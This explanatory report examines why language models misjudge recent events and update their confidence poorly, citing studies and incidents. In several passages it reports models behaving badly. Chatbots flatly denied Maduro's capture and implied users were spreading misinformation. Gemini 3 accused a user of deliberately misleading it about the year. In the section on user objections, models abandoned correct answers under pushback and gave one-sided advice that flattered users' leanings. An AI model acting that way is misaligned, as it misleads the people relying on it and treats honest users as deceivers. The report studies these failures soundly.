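| 30 November | Biden will become the lawful president-elect | Certified results in all six disputed states | 97–99% |
| 1 December | Fraud did not change the result | Barr's interim finding; Georgia's hand count; failed lawsuits | 97–99% |
| 11 December | Fraud did not change the result | More rulings on the merits; the Supreme Court's order adds almost nothing on this point | 98–99% |
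| 14 December | Congress will confirm Biden's election | 306 electoral votes; both houses would have to agree to reject any | About 99% |
| 7 January 2021 | Biden is the lawful president-elect | Completed count in Congress | Above 99.9% |
| July 2022 | Fraud did not change the result | 64 court cases, reviews in six states, and fewer than 475 potential cases against a combined margin of 311,257 | Above 99.9% |

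## Why do models misjudge recent events?

Models misjudge recent events partly because their training data contains little text about them, most of it written early. A model whose training data ended in mid-November 2020 would have learned about the US presidential election mostly from polls, partial counts and reports that the race was still open. It would have seen almost none of the court rulings, audits and recounts confirming Biden's victory that anyone could read by the summer of 2022. Models also learn outdated facts alongside new ones, answer as if their training period were the present, fail to search when they should, and sometimes reject correct information.

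### Text about an event accumulates for years

People keep writing about an important event long after it happens. After the 2020 US election, reporters covered the count and then the lawsuits. Official reports, books, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions in articles about other subjects came later. A model trained soon after the event gets only the earliest of this writing, including most of what people wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

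A toy calculation illustrates the effect, using hypothetical numbers. Suppose websites published 40,000 pages treating the 2020 election as undecided before the race call on 7 November. They then published 2,000 pages a day naming Biden as the winner until his inauguration on 20 January 2021, and 200 a day after that. If *E* is the number of undecided pages and *L*(*t*) is the number of later pages published by the cutoff *t*, then

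$$\text{undecided share} = \frac{E}{E + L(t)}$$

| Training data ends (illustration) | Undecided pages | Pages naming Biden | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2020 | 40,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 14 November 2020 | 40,000 | 14,000 | 74% |
| 30 November 2020 | 40,000 | 46,000 | 47% |
| 20 January 2021 | 40,000 | 148,000 | 21% |
| 20 January 2022 | 40,000 | 221,000 | 15% |
| 20 January 2025 | 40,000 | 440,200 | 8% |

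Pages that describe the election as undecided stay in the training data, but their share shrinks as later pages are added, quickly at first and then slowly. A model's probability for "Biden" would not simply match these shares, because the model can use clues in the question, and developers remove duplicates and favour some sources over others. The calculation also leaves out pages that deny the result. None of the experiments below used a model whose training data ended between November 2020 and January 2021, so applying the argument to that election is an inference.

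### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured effective cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025. They collected about 80,000 news items, had a model draft about 8,400 questions, and chose by hand those that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke. One question was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Each model had to give a short answer or write "I don't know", and another model scored the answers from 0 to 2. The researchers then used an algorithm to detect dates when the average score suddenly dropped.

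| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Detected drops | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B's knowledge dropped off ten months before its stated cutoff, and its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 out of 2. It still tried to answer two thirds of the later questions. If declined questions scored zero, its answers averaged about 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted about one in twenty of the questions after its last drop and averaged about 1.0 on those, although that average probably comes from fewer than twenty answers. The instructions asked for the answer alone, so neither model could hedge.

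Claude Sonnet 4's score had already fallen from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model mainly on text up to early 2023 and added a smaller amount of later text. But the scores of four other models, from Google, Mistral and Moonshot AI, first fell one week later. Four companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage at almost the same time, so a change in the questions or in the supply of web text seems a better explanation for at least part of the drop.

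A recent web crawl also contains a lot of old text. Pęzik and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues traced early effective cutoffs to outdated pages in web crawls and to duplicates that developers had failed to remove. Text collected in 2024 can therefore teach a model mostly about earlier years.

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on claims from before 2024 and claims from 2025, asking them to answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The F1 score of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, fell from 70.07 on the older claims to 48.74 on the recent ones. (F1 measures classification quality, and this version gives true and false claims equal weight.) Its "unknown" answers rose from 7.5% to 29%, but it still gave a verdict on 71% of the recent claims. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth on those claims was −0.02, about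 what random guessing would produce.

All seven models did worse on the 2025 claims. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell the least, from 72.91 to 64.36. The training cutoff may not explain the whole drop, because the recent claims may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to their date.

### Old and new facts inside the same model

A model does not necessarily discard an old fact when it learns a new one. Training mixes documents from many years, and all of them adjust the same parameters. A page may have no date, or may refer only to "Tuesday". An article from 4 November 2020 explaining why the AP had not yet called Pennsylvania stays online, and a copy made in 2023 may not show that the race was decided long before.

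*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models using 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach. The models were small and open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had no chatbot training. When a question such as "Who is the president of this country?" gave no date, each model favoured the earlier office-holder over the later one in 53% to 54% of cases.

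A model might favour the older name because it never learned the newer one, so Hossain and colleagues kept only the cases in which the newer name had a reasonably high probability once the question included a date. Models still favoured the older name in 4.1% to 10.3% of these cases, depending on the model, when the question had no date. Adding a date before the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. Copying the model's internal activity from the dated question into the undated one, at a single layer, flipped the answer in 72% to 85% of the cases they tested, which is good evidence that the models had learned the newer fact.

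However, these conflicts account for only a minority of the outdated answers. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate of conflicts, at about 7% of all handovers, but it favoured the earlier name in more than half of them all. Most of its outdated answers came from facts that it had learned weakly or not at all, or that it did not recall even when given a date.

Conflict was most common for heads of state, at 6.6% to 23.5%, and in the three larger models the rate peaked for handovers in 2020 and 2021, which include Trump's to Biden. But Hossain and colleagues tested models on who holds a post, not on how they weigh provisional reports against final ones, so the comparison with election-night coverage is only suggestive. Their automatic conflict detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on a ranking measure where chance is 0.50, so a chatbot can't yet reliably use one to warn the user.

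*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) explains how a date in the question helps a model recall facts. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020, so "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single correct ending without a year. Niwa and colleagues tested four open-weight models on facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, and blocked the flow of information from the year to other parts of the question.

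The correct answer became less probable when researchers cut the link from the year to the person's name in the early and middle layers, and also when they cut the link from the year to the last word in the middle and later layers. The year therefore affects the answer both by changing how the model represents the person and by directly favouring the matching answer at the end. When the researchers copied the internal state for a name from a question about one year into a question about another, the first year's answer became more probable and the second year's less so. Answers for other years barely changed.

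Niwa and colleagues tested only facts whose answer had changed over time and for which a model already gave the correct answer for at least two different years. Their findings help explain why adding "as of 2022" to a question can bring out a newer fact the model has learned, though no wording can bring out a fact it hasn't learned.

### Treating the training period as the present

Unless its input gives the date, a model has to infer it from training text that ends before anybody uses the model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, four months after its stated cutoff, and people kept using it after that. Without other information, a model should assume that its knowledge is at least several months old.

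Models often give a training cutoff earlier than their real one. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 for its cutoff, it answered November 2023, a year before the date xAI gives. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, nearly three years before the date OpenAI gives. The researchers suggest that the second answer reflects either cautious training or poor self-assessment. Another reason may be that people keep writing about events after they happen, so a model's training data contains less text about its last year than will eventually exist.

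The same family of models can give the right year in one product and the wrong year in another. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in the Gemini web app but gave it as May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user attributed the correct answer to the app's tools, which can look up the date. The forum post *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a coding assistant that suggested invented links for a user's website, while the Gemini app supplied good ones. These are individual complaints rather than controlled tests, but they suggest that testing a model in one product is a poor way to predict whether it will give the correct date in another.

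### How chatbots answered about Nicolás Maduro

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism wrote for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes what happened when Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about the raid hours after it took place.

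ChatGPT denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela, replying, "That didn't happen." The version *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that the question's premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". It added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

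Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question correctly, and that ChatGPT seemed to do so a couple of hours later. Republic World (2026) published its own test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok on 5 January, and most of them gave accurate answers.

The denials treated missing information as evidence that nothing had happened. A model whose data ends in September 2024 will contain no report of a capture in January 2026 whether or not it took place:

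$$P(\text{no report in training} \mid \text{captured}) = P(\text{no report in training} \mid \text{not captured}) = 1$$

By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false should not change the model's confidence in that claim. Finding nothing in a thorough search of that day's news would have been strong evidence against the capture, because a real capture would have produced many reports.

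A well-calibrated chatbot could have replied that its training data ended in September 2024 and that it needed to check. It would then have searched, found Trump's announcement and reported it with the source. If the search tool had failed, it could still have said that the event was too recent for it to confirm or deny. Perplexity included a date in its answer but still rejected the premise and suggested that somebody had misled the user.

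EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that many of the images circulating online were fake, although the White House had confirmed the operation. A chatbot that had searched could have reported both facts, without treating the fake images as evidence that the capture was invented.

### Why a chatbot may not search

An old knowledge cutoff cannot fully explain the Maduro answers. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in two days, so CJR attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Marcus suspects that OpenAI had already patched the problem on the first day. If so, the answer changed because of a repair rather than random variation, but ChatGPT could already search the web when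 it first failed.

Searching takes time and computing power, so companies use automated systems, whose workings they do not disclose, to decide which questions need it. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore given it fewer resources. So a chatbot can fail to search for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence.

Confidence matters too, and a simple decision rule shows why. Let *p* be the model's confidence in the answer from memory, *L* the cost of a wrong answer and *c* the cost of a search that always finds the right one. Searching is worthwhile when

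$$(1-p)L > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as having to search, the model should search whenever its confidence is below 99%. A model that is 99.9% sure, based on text from 2024, that Maduro is in power will skip the search. The rule is sound, but the 99.9% is the model's confidence about September 2024, and the user is asking in January 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten national leaders leaves office each year. The chance that a given leader is still in office 15 months after the cutoff is then 0.9^1.25, or about 88%. That is low enough to trigger a search, even without considering why the user is asking.

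*Wired* called the outdated answers "expected behavior" and reminded readers that AI platforms may rely on old information. CJR objects that companies advertise live search as the solution, and calls the failure to use it on a simple news question a product defect. CJR has the better argument, because users cannot see the system that decides whether to search and have no reason to expect a service advertised as current to answer with information from 2024.

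### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Even a model that receives correct information may reject it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Google had trained the model only on data through 2024 and that it was initially offline. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes Karpathy as saying, "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025". He tried repeatedly to prove the date, but the model dismissed each attempt and suggested he was deliberately misleading it.

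Once the model had access to live information, it accepted the date. Its replies expressed astonishment and apologised for the earlier accusations. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that other people responded with similar stories of trying to convince language models of facts such as who their political leaders were.

A likely cause is the training data. In text written before 2025, almost every passage set in late 2025 is a plan, a forecast or fiction. A model trained on that text may therefore treat a genuine document from late 2025 as fiction too. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. According to Google's summary of its reasoning, the model treated the piece as a "purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". If a model reads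 search results in the same way, finding the right page may not correct its mistake.

Some suspicion is reasonable, because users sometimes give chatbots false information. An offline model could not have verified the date, but it could have answered that its data ended in 2024 and that 2025 was entirely plausible. The more reliable the evidence is, the more it should change a model's confidence. A claim about the year needs very little support, because time always passes after training ends.

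### Supplying the date

Developers can put the current date in a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), and many open-weight models come with code that does this automatically. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured the side effects by changing only the date, using nine dates between 2024 and 2026. They tested six models on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and coding.

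Switching between two such dates changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Average scores moved by only about two percentage points, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. Moving the date by one day flipped 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. A plausible date therefore does little harm on average, although it can change individual answers.

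Extreme dates hurt performance more. When the system prompt gave a date in the year 3846, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 36.5 points. Zahran and colleagues attribute the large losses in the Llama models mostly to refusals triggered by the odd dates. The correct answers in all these tests did not depend on the date, so the experiment does not measure how much a date helps with recent news.

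Telling a chatbot the current date cannot supply facts missing from its training data. In daily use, the training data ends before that date, so the model may have no newer fact to recall. The date is still useful because the model can use it to work out how old its knowledge is and decide to search.

### Supplying facts and rules for searching

An operator can also write recent facts into the system prompt, as Anthropic did with its notice about two models it suspended in 2026. This suits a few important facts that many people ask about, such as the result of a national election. It works even when the search tool is unavailable, but someone has to choose the facts and keep them up to date. A note written on 4 November 2020 that nobody had won the presidential election would have been out of date within four days.

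For a list of recent events, incomplete coverage is a bigger problem than length. Pęzik and colleagues used about seven news questions a week, or 364 a year. At 25 tokens each, a year's answers would take up about 9,100 tokens, which a current model can easily handle. But on average, ten news outlets had reported each story they selected, so a list like that would leave out last night's council election. A model that took the list as complete might wrongly conclude that nothing else had changed.

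For everything else, the model needs to search, and it should decide when to do so based on whether the answer could have changed since the cutoff, as well as on how sure it is. Questions about office-holders, election results, prices and current laws should trigger a search. Other time-sensitive questions are harder to spot because they don't contain words such as "latest" or "today" that a rule could look for. For example, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre needed intervention. It relied on older, less protective American standards and did not mention that the European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024.

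When models do search, they correct many of their errors. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search for the claims it had got wrong, and it corrected 53% of them. Moonshot-V1, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, corrected 60%. To save money, the researchers did not rerun the claims that the models had got right, so their experiment can't show how often searching turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

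A search can also return early reports that are accurate but easy to misread, such as reports of Trump's election-night lead in Pennsylvania. A model that knew the date, searched promptly and believed every page could still have mistaken an early lead for the final result and named the wrong winner.

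## Do models change their confidence correctly when new evidence arrives?

Models often change their confidence by the wrong amount. In experiments, some became more confident as they read more text, even when the text lacked the decisive fact. Others changed their confidence in the wrong direction after a headline, or gave up correct answers because a user objected. Bayes' rule is the standard for judging these changes because it determines how far a piece of evidence should move a probability.

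### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. For a claim *H* and new evidence *E*, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

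Suppose a challenger has a 20% chance of winning a mayoral election, and a news agency reports that she won. The agency would report this in 95% of cases where she won and 5% of cases where she lost, so the likelihood ratio is 19. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 4.75, which is a probability of 83%. If a second agency, equally reliable and with its own reporters at the count, also reports that she won, her odds rise to about 90, which is a probability of 98.9%.

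Training data from 2024 would contain no report of Maduro's capture whether or not he was captured later. The missing report therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed a model's confidence. A new official inquiry into an old election should lower confidence in the result only to the extent that such an inquiry is more likely if the result was wrong than if it was right.

### Ten copies of one report

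Suppose ten websites reprint the first agency's report. A model that treated them as ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 19 ten times and reach about 1.5 trillion to one. The right answer is still about 83%, because if the agency made a mistake, all ten websites repeat it.

Additional articles that repeat the agency's verdict add a little evidence when each one might misreport it, for example by reversing it 10% of the time.

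| Articles relaying one agency report | Correct likelihood ratio | Ratio if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 37.7 |
| 10 | 19.0 | about 76 million |

Extra copies of an agency's report make its contents clearer, but they can never be stronger evidence than the report itself. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) points out that counting a shared source only once discards the evidence that extra copies add, so a model told to ignore repeats can discount them too much.

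On the morning of 4 November 2020, a web search would probably have found many pages naming Biden as the winner in Arizona, most of them relaying the early calls by Fox News and the AP. The number of pages would have suggested near-certainty, even though only those two newsrooms had called the state and four major networks were still waiting.

Journalists' two-source rule requires independent sources, not just separate publications, which makes it hard to automate. Programs often compare texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that, measured this way, independent reports of an event are nearly as similar to the original article as rewritten copies are. A search tool that groups articles by event may therefore mix real confirmations with copies. Shared names and quotations are a better clue that one article copied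 another.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most of the models it tested take some account of when messages share a source. But it also found that naming a source changed how much weight a model gave to a message, even when nothing verified that the message came from that source.

### Why a good forecaster can't predict its own revisions

If a model expects to be more confident tomorrow, it should be more confident now. Suppose it gives Biden a 60% chance tonight, and the morning's results are equally likely to move that to 80% or 40%. The average is 60%, so tonight's figure is consistent. If the move to 80% had a three-in-four chance, the average would be 70%, and the model should already say 70%. In general,

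$$E[\,p_{\text{next}} \mid \text{what the model knows now}\,] = p_{\text{now}}$$

A model's confidence should have no predictable average change as new evidence arrives, which statisticians call the martingale property. One direction can still be more likely than the other. Once the outcome is known, a calibrated 90% forecast will rise by 10 points nine times in ten and fall by 90 points the other time, so the average change is zero.

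Biden's share of Pennsylvania's vote rose predictably as officials counted the mail ballots, so a forecaster who knew about those ballots should have allowed for the rise on election night. One election can't show whether a forecaster revises correctly, just as it can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. An evaluator has to average over many questions, including those where the favourite lost.

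He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. As each model reasoned about a question, a separate model scored the belief it expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The researchers then measured how well each belief predicted the next change:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

For a rational forecaster, the slope β₁ is zero. A positive slope means the model tends to move further towards what it already believed, and a negative slope means it tends to move away from it. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for debates from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. At a slope of 0.103, the gap between a belief of 80% and a belief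 of 20% grows by about 6 percentage points at each step.

Random scoring errors are unlikely to explain the positive slope, since they would push it below zero. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average slope only from 0.075 to 0.072. On forecasting questions, models with larger slopes also tended to have worse Brier scores. But the models received no new outside evidence, so the experiment shows that reasoning alone can inflate confidence and doesn't measure how models respond to news.

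Another test compares how much a forecast moves with how much uncertainty it removes. If *p* is the probability at each step, then for a rational forecaster

$$E\Bigl[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Bigr] = E\bigl[\,p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\,\bigr]$$

A forecast that goes straight from 50% to 100% has a movement of 0.25 and removes 0.25 of uncertainty. One that goes from 50% to 90%, back to 50%, to 90% again and finally to 100% removes the same amount but has a movement of 0.49. If movement exceeds the uncertainty removed across many questions, the forecaster is overreacting. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to AI agents.

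### Forecasts before and after a headline

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) directly tested how models respond to news. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish probability forecasts, and kept those with at least 100 forecasts. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something might have happened, so they searched for articles from the week before the comment and picked the one most similar to it.

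This gave 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. Each model forecast twice, once as of the question's date and once as of the news item's date, with the headline included. The researchers compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period.

They used the community forecast because judging a single update by the final outcome would be unfair. News on 5 November 2020 that Biden's lead in Arizona was shrinking should have lowered estimates of his chances there, even though he later won the state.

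The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and they did badly. When they stated their confidence, their forecasts moved in the same direction as the community's, or stayed unchanged when the community's did, in only 22% to 35% of cases. Choosing at random between up, down and unchanged would match a third of the time. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that models often get the direction right. On average, every model's forecast was further from the community's after the news than before.

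The measurement may be part of the problem. The models answered on a scale of 1 to 10, so they could not report a shift of two or three percentage points, while any movement in the community forecast counted as a change. But measuring confidence by token probabilities and counting changes under five percentage points as no change did not improve agreement. Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the models' updates were much too small, but this finding is harder to interpret because they rescaled the human forecasts so that complete certainty in the right outcome became about 0.73.

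The models did better when asked only whether a headline should move the forecast up, down or not at all. The best, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, agreed with the community 49% of the time. This suggests that models can partly recognise which way evidence points even when their probabilities don't change accordingly.

The larger models did worse when given more news. When Yuan and colleagues supplied every news item up to that date instead of only the latest, the Llama model's agreement fell from 34% to 30% on stated confidence and from 49% to 44% on the simpler question. The agreement of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 35% to 32% on stated confidence. Both models more often predicted a change when the community's forecast had stayed the same.

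One possible reason is double counting, since later articles usually repeat earlier ones. A chatbot that searches the web also reads many articles at once, so it faces the same difficulty. But current models are far more capable than the ones in this experiment and may handle a long series of articles much better.

### Too much weight on recent headlines

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested larger models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) on 150 forecasting questions. Each model answered first without news and then with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created. The researchers conclude from the models' reasoning that the models give recent headlines too much weight compared with longer-term patterns and often treat rumours as facts.

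One question was whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%, it answered yes with 65% confidence, and it was wrong. Moving from a 15% to a 65% chance of yes requires a likelihood ratio of about 10.5. Headlines about possible increases are common whether or not the increases happen, so they must be far less informative than that.

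Another example is less convincing. A model changed its answer from no to yes on whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June after reading about "record highs". The correct answer was no, but the model had given only 54% confidence, and a single miss at nearly even odds doesn't show that the change was unreasonable.

The scores don't show that news is harmful overall. Across all 150 questions, accuracy with news fell by two to four points for three of the models and rose by about three for GPT-5, and differences that small could easily be chance. On politics, which had only 25 questions, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 64% to 72% with news, a difference of two answers, and its Brier score improved from 0.21 to 0.18.

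Yuan and colleagues report that models underreact to new evidence, while Karkar and Chopra report that models overreact. Both findings can be true because the two teams tested different models, and the same model can ignore an important headline and overreact to an unimportant one.

### Evidence-state calibration

A model can be calibrated on average and still ignore the evidence, like a weather forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on half the days. The model's confidence then doesn't help in deciding whether to answer now or wait for more information.

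Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, call the evidence available at a given moment an evidence state. Their standard, evidence-state calibration, has two requirements. Before answering, the model's confidence *c* should match its probability *p* of answering correctly. And when the evidence changes from state *s* to state *t*, confidence should change by the same amount as that probability:

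$$c_t - c_s \approx p_t - p_s$$

They also developed a training method called SuffiCE. For each question, they prepare several versions with different pieces of the evidence. The model answers each version ten times, and they record the share of correct answers. The model then gets the same evidence and chooses between answering now and seeking more information. Training adjusts the model's probability of choosing to answer now until it matches the recorded share.

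Li and colleagues tested SuffiCE on four models, using medical cases and questions that require combining facts from three paragraphs. It reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the same models before training. It also did 5% to 28% better than a simpler method that only rescales the original confidence. Training only on complete evidence worked less well, so the training needed to include cases where some evidence was missing.

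Before training, the models' confidence rose with every relevant paragraph, whether or not it made the question answerable. On questions where each fact led to the next, the model's average confidence after the first two paragraphs was 0.71, but it was right only 6% of the time. After training, its confidence at that point was 0.16 and rose only when the last paragraph arrived.

One of the medical cases was a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Only a biopsy could confirm the diagnosis.

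| Evidence shown | Share of answers correct | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The trained model was still too confident when given only the history, but it clearly distinguished the decisive test from the suggestive one. An untrained model following an election might make the same mistake, growing more certain with each article about a partial count even though none covered the remaining ballots.

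Li and colleagues did not test their method on news or with live searches. Training also requires known answers, which developing claims don't yet have. Developers could instead train the model on past elections, showing it only what reporters had published by each date.

### When a user objects without giving evidence

A user's disagreement is evidence against a model's answer only if users are more likely to disagree when the answer is wrong. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replied to models' answers with randomly chosen persuasive messages. The messages carried no information about the right answer, so they should not have changed the models' confidence.

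The calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B rose by 10 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions. On one set of trivia questions, the error rose from 6% to 26%. The model changed correct answers to wrong ones much more often than the reverse. In about 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had just abandoned a correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small separate network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity at each turn, taking the earlier conversation into account. This cut the error after the trivia pushback to about 2%. The model's internal activity therefore contained the information needed for a well-calibrated estimate, even though its ordinary confidence did not reflect it.

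*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared models with an ideal Bayesian observer. The models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their initial answer, but they also favoured that answer when they could see it.

An objection can prompt a model to check its work, so a changed answer isn't always a bad sign. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) distinguished such changes from harmful ones by testing eleven models, with a control in which the model answered again without pushback. Six of the models also worked on arithmetic problems with known answers.

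When challenged on arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated. Under four of six polite objections, the share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in. When a user stated a contrary opinion, 98% of its replies without visible working switched sides, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Measuring only how often models change their answers would not distinguish recalculating from giving in.

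Huang and Zhang also found that, on moral questions, a user's contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when the model had been nearly evenly split. Some of this difference is reasonable, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a probability from 50% to 67% but only from 99% to 99.5%. However, on questions where all 21 of its earlier answers had agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 still changed its answer 17.5 points more often than in the control, which one stranger's opinion can hardly justify.

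Newer models seem to resist pressure from users better. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models in conversations where a user pressed them four times, and the more recent models gave way less often. In one scene, the user insisted that 5 × 9 is 54. But only two of the nine scenes concerned facts, while the others involved requests such as writing a false doctor's note. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) queried 102 models about people's decisions, and every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. A model that resists a plain falsehood may therefore still give one-sided advice.

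A user who merely insists that Trump won the 2020 election gives the model almost no evidence about the count, because many people would believe this whichever candidate had won. If the user supplies a court ruling or an audit, the model can assess it.

### When prior knowledge should outweigh the data

Bayes' rule also determines when a model should keep doubting a claim despite evidence for it. If the claim starts with probability *p*, the evidence makes it more likely than not only when

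$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

To reach 50%, a claim that starts with a 0.1% chance of being true needs evidence at least 999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An odd pattern in a chart rarely provides evidence this strong, but an official confirmation backed by several independent reporters may well. The starting probability must also be up to date and supported by its own evidence. ChatGPT's confidence that Maduro was still in power was out of date because it came from 2024.

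In *Change One Label, Flip the Verdict* (2026), the Election Truth Alliance, which campaigns to question the 2024 US result, showed 45 models three charts of precinct results from Georgia's 2024 presidential election. One version of the charts named the election, and the other removed every clue to the place and contest. The models often called the unlabelled charts suspicious. When the data was identified as coming from a US election, most shifted towards ordinary politics and demographics as the explanation.

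The group describes this shift as bias because the charts had not changed. It suggests safety training as one possible cause but acknowledges that the test can't distinguish this from other causes. The models may instead have made proper use of background knowledge.

Labeling charts with the place and year of an election can legitimately change a model's conclusion substantially. Suppose the pattern in the charts is four times as likely with large-scale fraud as without it. If a model gives an unidentified election a 20% chance of such fraud, the charts raise this to 50%. If it gives Georgia in 2024 a 0.1% chance, the same charts raise it to only 0.4%, even though the model gives them the same weight in both cases.

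The label can also change the likelihood ratio. The charts show many precincts with both high turnout and strong support for one candidate. This pattern can be a sign of ballot stuffing, but it can also appear where regular voters live among neighbours with similar politics. Given the location, a model can estimate how likely the innocent explanation is. It may also have learned that Georgia uses paper ballots, which auditors counted by hand in 2020 to check the machines.

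The change in verdict is therefore poor evidence of bias. Removing the label also removes relevant information, so there is no reason to treat the answer about the unlabelled charts as the neutral one. The group chose these charts so that any unusual clustering would stand out, which may have made fraud seem more likely when the models had no other information.

The group's stronger complaint is that, once the charts carried the US label, models described published, peer-reviewed techniques for detecting fraud as claims circulating online. Background knowledge can't justify that error, because whether researchers have published a method doesn't depend on which country the data comes from. The group is also right to worry that a model might dismiss any sign of fraud in a US election, however strong.

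A fair test would need both elections known to be clean and elections with proven fraud. It should include American examples, such as the 2018 congressional race in North Carolina's ninth district, which the state reran because of absentee-ballot fraud. Researchers could also add known amounts of fraud to clean results and check whether the models' confidence that fraud occurred rises with the amount. If a model's confidence stays near zero when the results are labeled as American, however much fraud the data contain, the model is biased, or at least unable to learn from evidence.

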